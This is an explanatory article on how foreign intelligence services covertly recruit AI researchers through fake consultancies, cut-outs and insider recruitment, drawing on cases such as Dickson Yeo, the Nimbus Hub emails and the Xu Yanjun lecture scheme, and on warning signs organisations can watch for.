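# How foreign intelligence services covertly recruit AI researchers, and how organisations can detect it

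## What covert recruitment is and why AI researchers are targets

Covert recruitment means getting a person's work, knowledge or access while hiding who wants it. Intelligence services have long used it against diplomats, soldiers and defence engineers, and American officials say that foreign services now use it against people who build artificial intelligence. Some companies use much the same methods to hire engineers who would turn down the job if they knew who the real employer was. Recruits may be knowingly spying, or they may have answered an advertisement, done honest work and never learned who was paying for it.

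An invented case illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose a ministry wants to know how a foreign laboratory trains its AI models. The ministry is the *principal*, the government or company for which the work is really done. It pays a businessman abroad to contact the laboratory's staff. He is a *cut-out*, a person or body standing between the principal and the recruit to make it hard to connect them. The businessman sets up a research firm with a website and a payroll. The firm is a *front company*, a business that hides its real owner or purpose, even if it produces useful software. A local accountant signs the company papers as a *nominee*, in place of the real owner. The ministry is the firm's *beneficial owner* because it actually controls the firm. Real cases may have one of these layers or all of them.

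An *insider* is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or staff. A *recruited insider* already has the job when a principal persuades, pays or pressures them to help. A *planted insider* takes the job to serve the principal, under a true or false identity.

A *talent programme* is a government scheme that pays experts abroad to bring their skills to its country. Many governments run one, and joining is usually lawful. American law calls a programme "malign" only if its sponsor is in a country of concern (China, Iran, North Korea or Russia) and it attaches certain conditions, such as handing over intellectual property without permission or hiding membership from an employer. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) publishes a list of programmes it considers malign.

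### Two questions that sort the methods

Official warnings tend to treat different recruitment methods as one. It helps to distinguish them by whether the researcher knows who they are serving, and whether they still work for the organisation whose knowledge the foreign intelligence service wants.

| | Still works for the target organisation | Has left it |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not know the principal** | Deceived consultant | Deceived employee of a front company |
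| **Knows the principal** | Recruited insider or planted insider | Knowing hire, for instance through a talent programme |

A deceived consultant keeps their day job and writes reports on the side. Kommersant's *CNN* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a CNN investigation, describes a network of sham companies that suspected Chinese intelligence operatives set up to reach current and former US officials. Applicants could write paid research for these companies without learning who the final client was. The reports need not contain secrets. Current and former FBI staff believe that unclassified reports can expose weak points in American security policy when enough of them are combined.

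An employee deceived by a front company has resigned from their previous job to take what looks like an ordinary one, and works full time without knowing who really owns the company. Taiwanese authorities have accused mainland Chinese chip companies of hiring engineers in this way.

Recruited and planted insiders both work inside the organisation and both know they are working for a foreign service. A recruited insider starts working for the service after getting the job, and a planted insider starts before. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, listed both dangers in a filing to the US securities regulator before its stock market listing. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that it warned separately that states and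 competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies have a legal motive to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, so the warning about pressure proves little. The statement about false identities deserves more weight because it describes something that had already happened.

The order determines which defences can work. Checks at hiring have some chance of catching a planted insider but almost none of catching someone whom nobody has approached yet. The two questions in the table also affect which defences can work. A deceived person does not want to help the principal and may well raise the alarm if they recognise what is happening, whereas a knowing one will keep quiet. An employer can monitor its own systems for odd behaviour by current staff, but it cannot see what a former employee does at the next company.

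People can also move from one box to another. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, described online consulting companies that begin with harmless tasks, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, and then ask for classified data or a company's confidential information, according to a summary of his remarks by the law firm Steptoe. At some point between those requests, the deceived consultant becomes a recruited insider. American prosecutors alleged that fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*). An official who sells such material knows that something is wrong, even if the buyer's name is false. An insider can likewise believe that the client is a rival company when it is a state. So "knows whom they serve" is a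 matter of degree, and the table treats it as yes or no only for convenience.

The American government has a term that covers people in all four boxes. GAO's *National Security*, an October 2026 review by Congress's auditors, gives the FBI's definition of a "non-traditional intelligence collector" as someone whose main profession is not intelligence, who collects sensitive information for a foreign entity, actively or passively, and who works independently of any established intelligence organisation. A student who passes unpublished research to such an entity would count. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, added in an April bulletin that these collectors may act without knowing it and may be US citizens. It also warned that China and Iran may require or pressure their citizens abroad to report on their research or identify experts, or reward them for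 doing so. The term describes a role and gives no grounds for treating nationality as evidence. The bulletin also acknowledges the valuable contributions of researchers from abroad.

### What a researcher can supply

Some of an AI laboratory's knowledge is stored in files. The most valuable are probably the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run or retrain the model without paying for the original training. Other valuable files include the code that prepares data and spreads a training run over thousands of chips, and the chip designs at companies that make their own hardware.

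The rest is *tacit knowledge*, what people know but have not fully written down. Training recipes are partly tacit. A laboratory's documents may record which data went into a model and in what order, but the engineer who ran the job also remembers which warning signs mattered, what to do when the run became unstable, and which of the written settings nobody uses any more. Tacit knowledge also includes what the laboratory plans to try next year and which of its public statements its own staff do not believe.

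Failed experiments produce valuable knowledge that is easy to undervalue. Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty plausible ways to mix the training data, a trial of each costs $2 million, and exactly one works well. A rival that tries them in random order will need ten or eleven trials on average, costing about $21 million. If the rival can ask someone who remembers the answer, it needs only one trial to confirm it, which saves about $19 million and several months. That person can give the answer in one spoken sentence, without downloading anything or leaving a record in a security log. This is why *elicitation*, drawing out information through seemingly ordinary conversation, is worth an intelligence service's time.

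Unlike a document, a person can also answer unforeseen questions, adapt a method to different chips, look at a failing run and say what is probably wrong, and teach others to do the same. In a classic study from the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no laboratory trying to build a new kind of laser succeeded from written sources alone; those that succeeded had contact with people who already had one working. Stolen files are more useful in AI, because software runs the same way for whoever copies it and more of the craft is in the code. But stolen weights give a rival only one model, which starts to become outdated immediately. To make the next one, the rival needs people who have done it before, or slow and expensive practice.

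ClearanceJobs' *why your hiring process may be your greatest security risk* (2026), written for Americans who hold security clearances, makes the same point about defence work, that staff have institutional knowledge and expertise that hackers find hard to get by technical means alone. This is a trade publication's claim about a related industry, and there is little direct evidence on how much AI know-how moves with people.

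Hiring an organisation's researchers captures only some of its knowledge. Nobody can memorise a set of model weights. One specialist knows only one part of a large project, which gives a principal some reason to target whole teams. What people remember also goes out of date once they leave, so a source who is still inside can be worth more over time than a better engineer who has resigned.

All this makes AI researchers attractive to companies as well as foreign states. *China's spy network in the Golden State*, by Winton and Jarvie, quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that Silicon Valley matters to China because it gives access to innovations "at their earliest stages" as well as to existing technology. At that stage, an innovation is mostly in the heads of the people working on it. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), by the Indian news agency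 IANS, summarises a December 2026 New York Times article that named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as threats alongside China.

Some principals appear to look for such people systematically. In *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, Feng and Tatlow (2026) write about documents from a data centre at Jinan University in Guangzhou, which works on what the Chinese Communist Party calls overseas Chinese affairs. They interpret the documents as showing that the party uses this political work to find ethnic Chinese semiconductor experts around the world and win them for China, with Taiwan as a major target. The party presents its overseas work as building cultural ties. Headhunters also keep lists of experts, and being on a list is not evidence that someone has done anything wrong.

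### Where lawful hiring ends

A foreign company or government is not recruiting covertly if it advertises a job under its own name and hires a researcher who knows what they are joining. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants, all of them public. A researcher who accepts such an offer may not take the old employer's secrets along, but may use their general skill and experience in the new job. Judging by the headline, the open campaign has had limited success. That could tempt some employers to hide who they are, though it doesn't show that any have done so.

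An employer that hides its ownership also deceives the researchers it hires. The job may be ordinary engineering with a regular salary, but the researcher has not agreed to work for the real owner, as in the Taiwanese accusations above. Whether this is a crime depends on the country, especially its rules on foreign investment and technology exports. A concealed shareholder does not prove that a state is involved, because the hidden owner may be a private company with commercial aims.

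Theft for private gain need not involve a foreign party. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a confidential document about the project when he left to start his own company. President Trump later pardoned him. Espionage for a state requires a link to a government. The most relevant example is Linwei Ding, another former Google engineer, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for the benefit of China.

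These four things are legally different, but they can look alike from the outside for a long time because each may begin with a friendly message and a good offer. FBI officials told GAO that non-traditional collectors are hard to identify and investigate partly because their actions may not break any law until the information reaches a foreign entity; by then the employer has lost it.

### How common it is

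Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies knows how often foreign principals approach AI researchers, and those inside may not know either. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that spies are targeting the leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. According to IANS, the article was based on court records and more than twenty interviews with former law enforcement officials, company employees and security experts. One member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey traps", approaches that use romance or sex, had nearly doubled in a year, but this was an informed impression with no starting number. The two widely reported cases that autumn can't settle the question because both are disputed. An OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device has pleaded not guilty, and China's Foreign Ministry calls the claim that a Chinese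 agent was close to Nvidia's chief executive unsubstantiated. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The only regular count comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at "cleared" contractors, organisations that the American government has approved to handle classified information. These contractors must report suspicious contacts. The agency's analysts then identify the incidents in which a foreign entity was probably seeking sensitive information or technology, or trying to compromise an employee.

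In its September 2026 report, which covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DCSA identified roughly 2,900 incidents, according to IANS, up from more than 2,700 in the previous report. Over the same period, the number of suspicious-contact reports fell from about 32,000 to a little over 22,000, so analysts found an incident in about one report in eight, up from about one in twelve the year before. Foreign services may have tried harder while staff sent in fewer false alarms, or the analysts may have changed what they count. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right, and the number of reports varies a good deal anyway. It was nearly 24,000 in fiscal 2021, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

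The agency's breakdown by method is more useful here. For the earlier of the two years, DCSA (2026) attributed 28% of reported attempts to résumés sent to cleared companies, 21% to exploiting experts, for instance through paid consultations, and 16% to business dealings such as partnerships and supplier relationships. So about two thirds of the reported attempts came through routine business activity. The agency's announcement of the newer report, carried by Targeted News Service, again listed expert outreach and employment-related approaches before cyber operations.

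These figures cover defence contractors and universities that hold clearances, so they include an AI company only if it holds one too. DCSA's security reviews, of which GAO counted over 4,600 in fiscal 2025, are also aimed at cleared contractors. Foreign entities sought aeronautic systems most, followed by software and other services. The incidents counted are attempts, which may have failed, and many had nothing to do with recruitment. A successful recruitment is the event least likely to be reported, because the one person who could report it either hasn't noticed it or has a reason to stay silent.

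An AI company without a clearance has no comparable duty to tell the agency about a strange job applicant or an overly generous consulting offer. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed American agencies to build partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology, including by helping them vet staff, but according to IANS's summary, it applies to "willing" companies.

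## Fake consultancies and recruiters that approach researchers online

A deceived consultant rarely meets the intelligence service behind the work, and instead encounters a job advertisement or a polite message from a recruiter. In early June 2026, the security services of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint bulletin on how such approaches unfold. In the Government of Canada's edition, *Safeguarding our secrets*, the agencies accuse China's military intelligence services of posing as consultancies, think tanks and recruitment firms to buy information from people in the five countries.

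A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the accusation "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", according to The Record's *Five Eyes warns Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn China Spying Threat Prompts Warning From US, Allies* (2026) also quotes the Chinese embassy in London, which called the alliance's own spying "the real threat to peace-loving countries".

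The bulletin names no companies or recruits, and the agencies don't explain how they traced the recruiters to military intelligence, so readers have to take their word for it. The recruitment steps are easier to check because several more detailed cases follow much the same course.

### From advertisement to payment

The recruiters advertise on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and the freelance marketplace Upwork, usually for foreign policy or defence analysts. To applicants, this looks like ordinary work for a firm that claims to be based outside China, and sending a CV commits them to nothing. From the CV, the recruiter learns where the applicant has worked and on what, perhaps whom they know, and sometimes whether they hold a security clearance. According to the bulletin, the recruiters then rank the CVs by each applicant's likely access to sensitive information, rather than by ability as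 an honest employer would. Applicants can't see the ranking, and the friendly reply they receive is the same as one from an honest employer.

Any interview takes place remotely, and the recruiter hides their identity. The recruiter may ask about contacts in government or, with military applicants, about their unit's activities and its home base or ship. Applicants expect questions about their work, so these don't stand out. The answers show the recruiter how much information the applicant could access and how freely they talk about it. After describing their job for half an hour, an applicant will probably be willing to write a few pages on a subject in the news.

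The trial report is only a few pages long. The bulletin's examples of topics include China's relations with other countries and international trade, which an applicant can cover from newspapers. Below the joint text, Canada's intelligence service adds that the supposed clients pay for such reports. To the applicant, the report looks like a paid writing test, but it also shows the recruiter whether the applicant delivers and whether they volunteer information that no newspaper has printed.

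The recruiter then explains that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. This is the most important request, but the recruit can mistake it for a comment on the quality of their last piece of work. By now the recruit has a client and some income, and probably compares the new request with the previous one rather than with the advertisement. A case study in the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, released by New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, describes the same gradual move from a harmless article to more sensitive questions.

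Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later experiments found a much weaker effect on average, so writing a trial report does not mean that someone is close to betraying an employer, but a recruiter with hundreds of CVs needs only a few people to comply.

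At some point the recruiter suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app, saying it is more secure. Many honest business contacts do this too, and the recruit sees it as a trivial favour. But it also moves the conversation off the job site, where staff could spot the pattern and close the recruiter's account. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes how a man calling himself William Harrison, from a supposed Singapore risk consultancy, offered ICIJ reporters $300 an article plus "unlimited bonuses" without naming a topic. When he switched to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. His use of two names is suspicious, though a Hong Kong number or a Chinese name alone would not be.

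The recruit then receives payment, which the bulletin puts at a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. The money arrives through services such as PayPal and Wise, by Western Union or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met. The recruit sees a client who pays promptly, while the recruiter learns that this person will accept a stranger's money without asking many questions. The recruiter can then offer more for the next, more sensitive report. The payments also leave a record that the recruit might not want an employer to see, which could make it harder for the recruit to stop.

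The recruiter may never say who the client is. Canada's intelligence service thinks some recruiters withhold the client's identity so that the recruit can plausibly deny having known it.

### Thirteen seized websites

On 10 June 2026, a week after the bulletin, the FBI seized 13 internet domains that it linked to this kind of recruitment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department, FBI Disable 13 Websites Backed by Suspected Chinese Agents* summarises the affidavit, the sworn statement investigators gave the court to obtain the seizure warrants.

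According to the affidavit, the operators began creating sham consulting sites in November 2023. They invented some of the people behind the firms, stole the identities of others, and used AI-generated photographs. Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, have tracked these networks. The institute's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) points out that one firm's supposed staff had the same names as characters in the 2004 comedy *Anchorman*. A single web search could have exposed that firm.

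The operators advertised posts such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant" on Upwork and several smaller sites, including Wellfound, which specialises in start-up jobs. They used contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look legitimate. The agreements may also have discouraged recruits from asking colleagues about the client. The operators then pressed recruits for "insider" information and paid relatively large sums for reports, using online accounts in the names of fictitious people. According to the affidavit, they used cryptocurrency to hide their identities and the source of the money.

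The operators have denied that any foreign government was involved. The department's announcement names no defendants, and a judge needs only probable cause to grant a seizure warrant, which is a much lower standard than proof at trial. Investigators suspect conspiracy to bribe current and former officials, identity theft and international money laundering, none of which requires a foreign state's involvement. The announcement's headline refers to "suspected Chinese agents", whereas Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, attributes the sites to the Chinese government's intelligence services without qualification.

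The affidavit closely matches the bulletin, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both come from the FBI. The seizure also may not have stopped the operators for long. FDD notes that after American authorities took down a Russian influence operation's websites in 2024, its operators rebuilt them within 24 hours.

### Dickson Yeo

Better evidence comes from an older case. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting in the United States as an illegal agent of a foreign power. The court sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. Before the plea, Yeo and the prosecutors agreed on a written account of the facts, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, so there is no denial to weigh. However, some of the figures rely on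 what Yeo told investigators.

Chinese intelligence recruited Yeo in much the way he later recruited others. In 2015, as a doctoral student in public policy at the National University of Singapore, he gave a talk in Beijing on South-East Asian politics. People who said they represented Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. He later learned that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. He refused, but knowingly kept working for the operatives as an intermediary. He met one about 20 times and another about 25 times.

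In about 2018 an operative told Yeo to set up a fake consultancy and advertise jobs. Yeo gave it the same name as a well-known American firm and, by his account, received more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from military and government personnel with clearances. He passed on the interesting ones. He also searched a professional networking site, whose algorithm suggested more and more people like those he had already contacted. He checked the suggestions almost every day and later said that it felt almost like an addiction. His handlers advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether he and the target got on.

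The statement describes three recruits. The first, a civilian on the US Air Force's F-35B fighter programme, confided that he had money troubles. He wrote Yeo a report and told him what Japan's purchase of the aircraft might mean for the region. The second, who worked at the State Department, was dissatisfied and worried about his retirement. He wrote about a serving cabinet member for $1,000 or $2,000, and feared that his pension would be at risk if the department found out. The third, an Army officer at the Pentagon, wrote a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo had told him that the reports were for clients in Korea and elsewhere in Asia, and paid him at least $2,000 through his wife's bank account.

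Only the Army officer had answered the advertisement; Yeo found the other two on the networking site. One recruit from 400 CVs is a low yield, but the advertisement cost Yeo's handlers next to nothing, and they could keep the other CVs as a list of people to approach later.

One of the handlers told Yeo to obtain classified information from the officer and offered more money if the officer became a permanent source. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States, intending to ask the officer for this information and reveal that he worked for the Chinese government. Law enforcement stopped him at the airport and later arrested him, so we don't know how the officer would have responded. The statement contains no allegation that any of the three reports included classified material.

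Similar cases have since reached the courts. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* counts at least five in 2025 in which prosecutors accused current or former US government personnel of passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services, mostly Chinese. In nearly all of them, the first contact was online. Earlier years usually had one or two such cases, but the offences alleged in the 2025 cases often dated from 2024 or before, so part of the rise may reflect more active prosecution rather than more spying.

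### Nimbus Hub

Yeo had to write his own messages. The people behind Nimbus Hub, a supposed consultancy in Hong Kong, had help from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of accounts, since banned, that used the company's chatbot to draft emails from Nimbus Hub's staff. The emails invited state-level American officials and policy analysts in business and finance to give paid advice. The users told the model that each draft should present the firm as an authority on geopolitics, cite the recipient's public-sector career as proof that they were the perfect fit, and hint at bonuses while staying vague about the work. The drafts also had to reassure the recipient that the job was relaxing and confidential, and propose a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile to make the flattery specific.

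One account asked how to install software that swaps the user's face during live video, and said the instructions had to be simple because the users were novice programmers. If they got it working, a video call would no longer have proved much about who they were.

OpenAI thought the users were probably in mainland China, because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are less common in Hong Kong, and mostly worked during mainland office hours. These details help locate the users but do little to identify their employer. OpenAI described "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment", but found no evidence that anyone had replied and couldn't establish whether the emails had been sent. FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) goes further, saying that OpenAI had linked Nimbus Hub to operations "tied to Chinese intelligence activity".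 OpenAI's own text doesn't make that link, but compares the drafts to a foreign intelligence service's playbook.

There is now better evidence that somebody really used the Nimbus Hub name to approach people. According to FDD, the New York Times reported in May 2026 that a person claiming to work for Nimbus Hub had offered $10,000 to a staffer on the House of Representatives committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party. The person wanted insights into US policy on China, trade and Venezuela. The staffer told his supervisors, and the committee authorised him to continue the conversation to learn how the suspected spies worked.

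FDD's researchers had already exposed the firm's website in November 2025 as part of a network of more than 100 suspicious domains. A fake firm could apparently keep approaching people under its own name for months after public exposure. Another firm in FDD's research asked a former senior State Department official for an analysis of American plans for Venezuela, weeks before US forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. "They knew their target well here," the official told Nextgov/FCW. The Chinese embassy in Washington has told the same outlet that it opposes smears about "so-called 'spy risks' without factual basis".

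### How far this reaches AI researchers

Nearly everyone in these accounts worked in government or defence. The Five Eyes bulletin puts clearance holders and military personnel first, then people with less direct access, such as academics, journalists and think-tank staff. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Canada's own advice adds that foreign services recruit from the private and academic sectors and want technology as well as information.

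At a meeting in a Chinese hotel room, an operative told Yeo to obtain non-public information about the US Department of Commerce, artificial intelligence and the trade war between the US and China. This is the clearest evidence in a court record that this method has been used to gather intelligence on AI. But the other two subjects suggest that the handlers were more interested in what Washington would do about AI than in how anyone trains a model, and none of the reports that the statement describes dealt with AI.

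The most recent evidence about AI specialists concerns theft rather than recruitment. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the American cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes a "China-aligned" group, which the company calls TA419, that impersonated well-known economists and AI experts in July 2026 to steal login details. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the emails proposed collaboration on AI and then directed recipients to a website that collected passwords. In February, the group had also posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, according to CNN reporting that Stan relays in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026).

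Fewer than ten people received these messages. They worked on regulation, export controls and national strategy, and Proofpoint saw "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Proofpoint linked the group to China by its malware, servers and choice of targets. The choice of targets is weak evidence, since other governments would like to read the same emails. China's embassy didn't immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied hacking.

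A password thief and a recruiter can send the same opening message, even though the thief needs only one careless click and the recruiter needs someone who will keep working for months. A recruiter could also learn from a stolen mailbox whom its owner trusts and what they are working on. ICIJ's reporters encountered both tactics in one approach, when a supposed consultant from New York invited them to comment on a research document and sent a link to it that resembled links Chinese state-backed hackers had used before.

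There is good evidence that fake consultancies recruit officials, and some evidence that Chinese intelligence has wanted AI information and that hackers pose as AI insiders. None of these records describes a researcher at an AI company selling reports to a fake consultancy. The operators may prefer policy information, since a request for 2,000 words on trade suits a freelance site better than a question about why a training run failed. Such cases may also go unreported, because an AI researcher who sold a careless memo has less reason to admit it than an official with a clearance to protect. The defence figures somewhat support this second explanation, since contractors who have to report suspicious contacts report many approaches to experts.

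An intelligence service could easily adapt this method to AI researchers. In a hypothetical example, a "technology research firm" advertises for a part-time machine-learning analyst and pays $800 for a comparison of published training methods. The client is delighted with the work and asks which of the methods practitioners actually use. It then asks which ones the analyst's own employer has tried and dropped, and is now paying for information about the laboratory's failed experiments.

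### Chinese warnings about foreign recruiters

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service, tells Chinese citizens that foreign spies use much the same methods on them. Its most detailed example, published in June 2026, is about a scientist. *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, gives only his surname, Zhang. He had worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China and then took a postdoctoral post at a university abroad. There, a man called Bu, supposedly a project manager at an investment consulting firm, praised his talent, treated him to dinners and trips, and offered him well-paid work as an adviser. The first assignments were academic questions in his field, so Zhang signed a contract.

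When Bu learned that Zhang would be joining a defence institute back home, Bu introduced him to a colleague, Mai, as the firm's head for China. The questions moved on to Zhang's earlier research and then to classified projects. Zhang gave away some internal information, partly out of friendship and partly, the ministry says, because of the contract. After he returned home, the two men asked about a core component of a piece of equipment. Zhang, who by then had been through repeated counterespionage training, became suspicious, stopped cooperating and later told his employer. The ministry says that both men worked for an overseas intelligence service, which it doesn't name. It says it spared Zhang from prosecution because he hadn't known who they were, had broken off contact and reported it.

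Nobody outside the ministry can check this account, and there is no court record. The ministry wants people to confess, so a story in which a man confesses and goes free is useful to it. Even so, Zhang is closer to a typical AI researcher than anyone in Yeo's case. He is a young scientist abroad with a specialism and a plausible reason to consult.

The ministry has also issued broader warnings. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026) tells readers to beware of "so-called clients" who repeatedly ask for sensitive parameters or internal material under cover of academic or commercial cooperation. Like the Five Eyes agencies, the ministry argues that harmless-looking fragments can reveal secrets when combined. In November it described a supposed photographer who paid an unemployed man 500 yuan (about $70) per assignment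 to take pictures in border areas, according to Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases* (2026). The ministry also lists AI among the targets of foreign spy agencies, according to Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI* (2026).

The CIA openly seeks Chinese sources. In May 2025 it published two videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to get in touch, and its director, John Ratcliffe, said that recruiting people who can help steal secrets was part of the agency's job. China's Foreign Ministry condemned the videos as a political provocation. The videos were aimed at officials, and anyone who responds knows they are contacting the CIA, whereas Zhang, according to the ministry's account of the case, did not know who was asking.

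### Warning signs where generous offers are normal

Official lists of warning signs are written for people looking for government work, and some of the signs mean less in AI. *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees*, published in April 2025 by the American counterintelligence centre NCSC, warns of flattery, disproportionately high pay and a hiring process that takes weeks instead of months. A good machine-learning engineer may encounter all three with a genuine offer. An unnamed client isn't conclusive either, because expert networks, the legitimate firms that arrange paid calls between specialists and investors, often keep their clients' names confidential.

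Other warning signs are becoming less useful for everyone. Canada's list includes spelling mistakes and profile pictures that an image search finds elsewhere. A recruiter can now write messages with ChatGPT, which makes few spelling mistakes, and use a newly generated face, which has no earlier copy to find.

A recruiter can't easily avoid asking for non-public information, since that is what whoever employs the recruiter is paying for. A reputable expert network tells its experts not to disclose an employer's confidential information. A client who offers a higher fee for that information is asking them to do the opposite, and it then hardly matters to the researcher whether the client is a spy or a competitor. Payment from an account with no clear connection to the company is also hard to explain innocently, but it arrives only after the researcher has sent the first report.

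Asking someone else about an approach works better than studying the message. Alex Engler, a former White House official targeted by TA419, received an invitation to an AI policy project that appeared to come from Lynne Parker, also formerly of the White House. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he recognised the impostor after checking with others in the field. The congressional staffer went to his supervisors when he had only received an offer. Zhang waited until a routine one-to-one meeting at his institute, by which time he had already answered some of the questions.

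## Recruiting people who already work at an AI company

An intelligence service that wants something from a particular company has to pick someone who works there and win them over, which can take years. Intelligence officers call this the recruitment cycle, and usually divide it into spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling a source. James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, told an American jury in 2021 that every service follows the same steps. He called them "the bread and butter of our human intelligence business", according to *United States v. Xu* (2024), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit appeals court in one of the cases described below.

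### The stages, and what a cut-out adds to each

*Spotting* means finding people who have access to what the principal wants, or soon will. Much of the information about who works on what at an AI laboratory is public, since papers list their authors and networking sites show who has joined which team. Where it isn't, a cut-out such as a headhunter or conference organiser can collect names without attracting attention, because keeping lists of people is a normal part of the job. Ji Chaoqun, an engineering student in Chicago, gave Chinese intelligence biographical details of engineers and scientists in the United States whom it might recruit. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

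*Assessing* means working out what the person can actually access, what they want, and how they would react to an improper request. An officer learns this mostly through conversation, which a cut-out in the same professional circles can carry on over several months. Using a cut-out makes the assessment somewhat less accurate, because a cut-out paid for each promising contact has a reason to exaggerate.

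In the *developing* stage, the acquaintance becomes a relationship that the person values. It may involve dinners, introductions, career advice or a paid lecture, each small enough to explain to a colleague. An employee would probably think to mention a friendship with a foreign diplomat at work, but might not if the friend were a visiting professor or an investor, which is why a cut-out usually has a job of that kind.

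*Recruiting* is when the person agrees to help. This is the most dangerous moment for the intelligence officer, because someone who refuses may report the request. If a cut-out makes the request, a refusal exposes only the cut-out. The cut-out can also invent a more acceptable client, as Dickson Yeo did with the Army officer. Some sources never receive a clear request, and notice only in hindsight that the questions changed.

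*Handling* covers everything after recruitment, including setting tasks, paying the source and keeping them willing. A cut-out, or intermediary, can carry questions to the source and deliver the money, so that the source and the intelligence officer never meet. In AI, however, an intermediary who doesn't understand how a model is trained can't ask useful follow-up questions. Every extra person also makes phone calls and moves money that investigators might trace, and may later cooperate with them.

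### Why people agree

Many spies skip the first four stages by offering their services. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, covers 173 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1947, most of whom were convicted. Two thirds of those who started after 1990 had volunteered.

Herbig sorted spies' motives into money, divided loyalties (an attachment to another country or cause), grievance, a wish to please someone, coercion, thrills, and recognition or ego. Money was by far the most common motive in the 1980s. Of those who started spying after 1990, 57% acted solely from divided loyalties and only 7% solely for money. About 80% of the later group received no payment, in some cases because investigators caught them first.

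These percentages describe a few dozen people whom investigators identified, mostly from government and the armed forces. Volunteers may be over-represented, because an FBI agent can pose as the foreign buyer when someone offers secrets for sale. The finding on loyalty does not justify suspecting everyone with family or friends abroad, since millions of people have such ties and almost none of them spy.

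No comparable study of AI researchers exists, so how far each motive applies to them is partly guesswork. High salaries should make a modest bribe less tempting, though well-paid researchers can still have debts or an expensive divorce. Grievances have many possible sources in a young industry, such as a cancelled project or a dispute over credit. Vanity may be a bigger weakness than in other professions, because engineers whose best work is confidential can't publish it, and an invitation to lecture offers them an audience.

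Few of Herbig's cases involved coercion, but a study of Americans is a poor guide to researchers whose parents live within reach of the recruiting country's police. A remark about the parents' health may be enough to pressure the researcher without an explicit threat. A researcher pressured this way is a victim, but may keep quiet if they expect their employer to treat them as a suspect.

### A lecture invitation to a GE engineer

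Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, in the bureau for science and technology intelligence. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, paying their travel costs and a fee. Xu used the name Qu Hui and posed as an official of a provincial science association. Before each visit, he met Chinese aviation specialists and told them which technology he wanted. The specialists then met the visitor themselves, which let them ask technical questions that an intermediary couldn't. Afterwards they judged what the information was worth and what to ask next.

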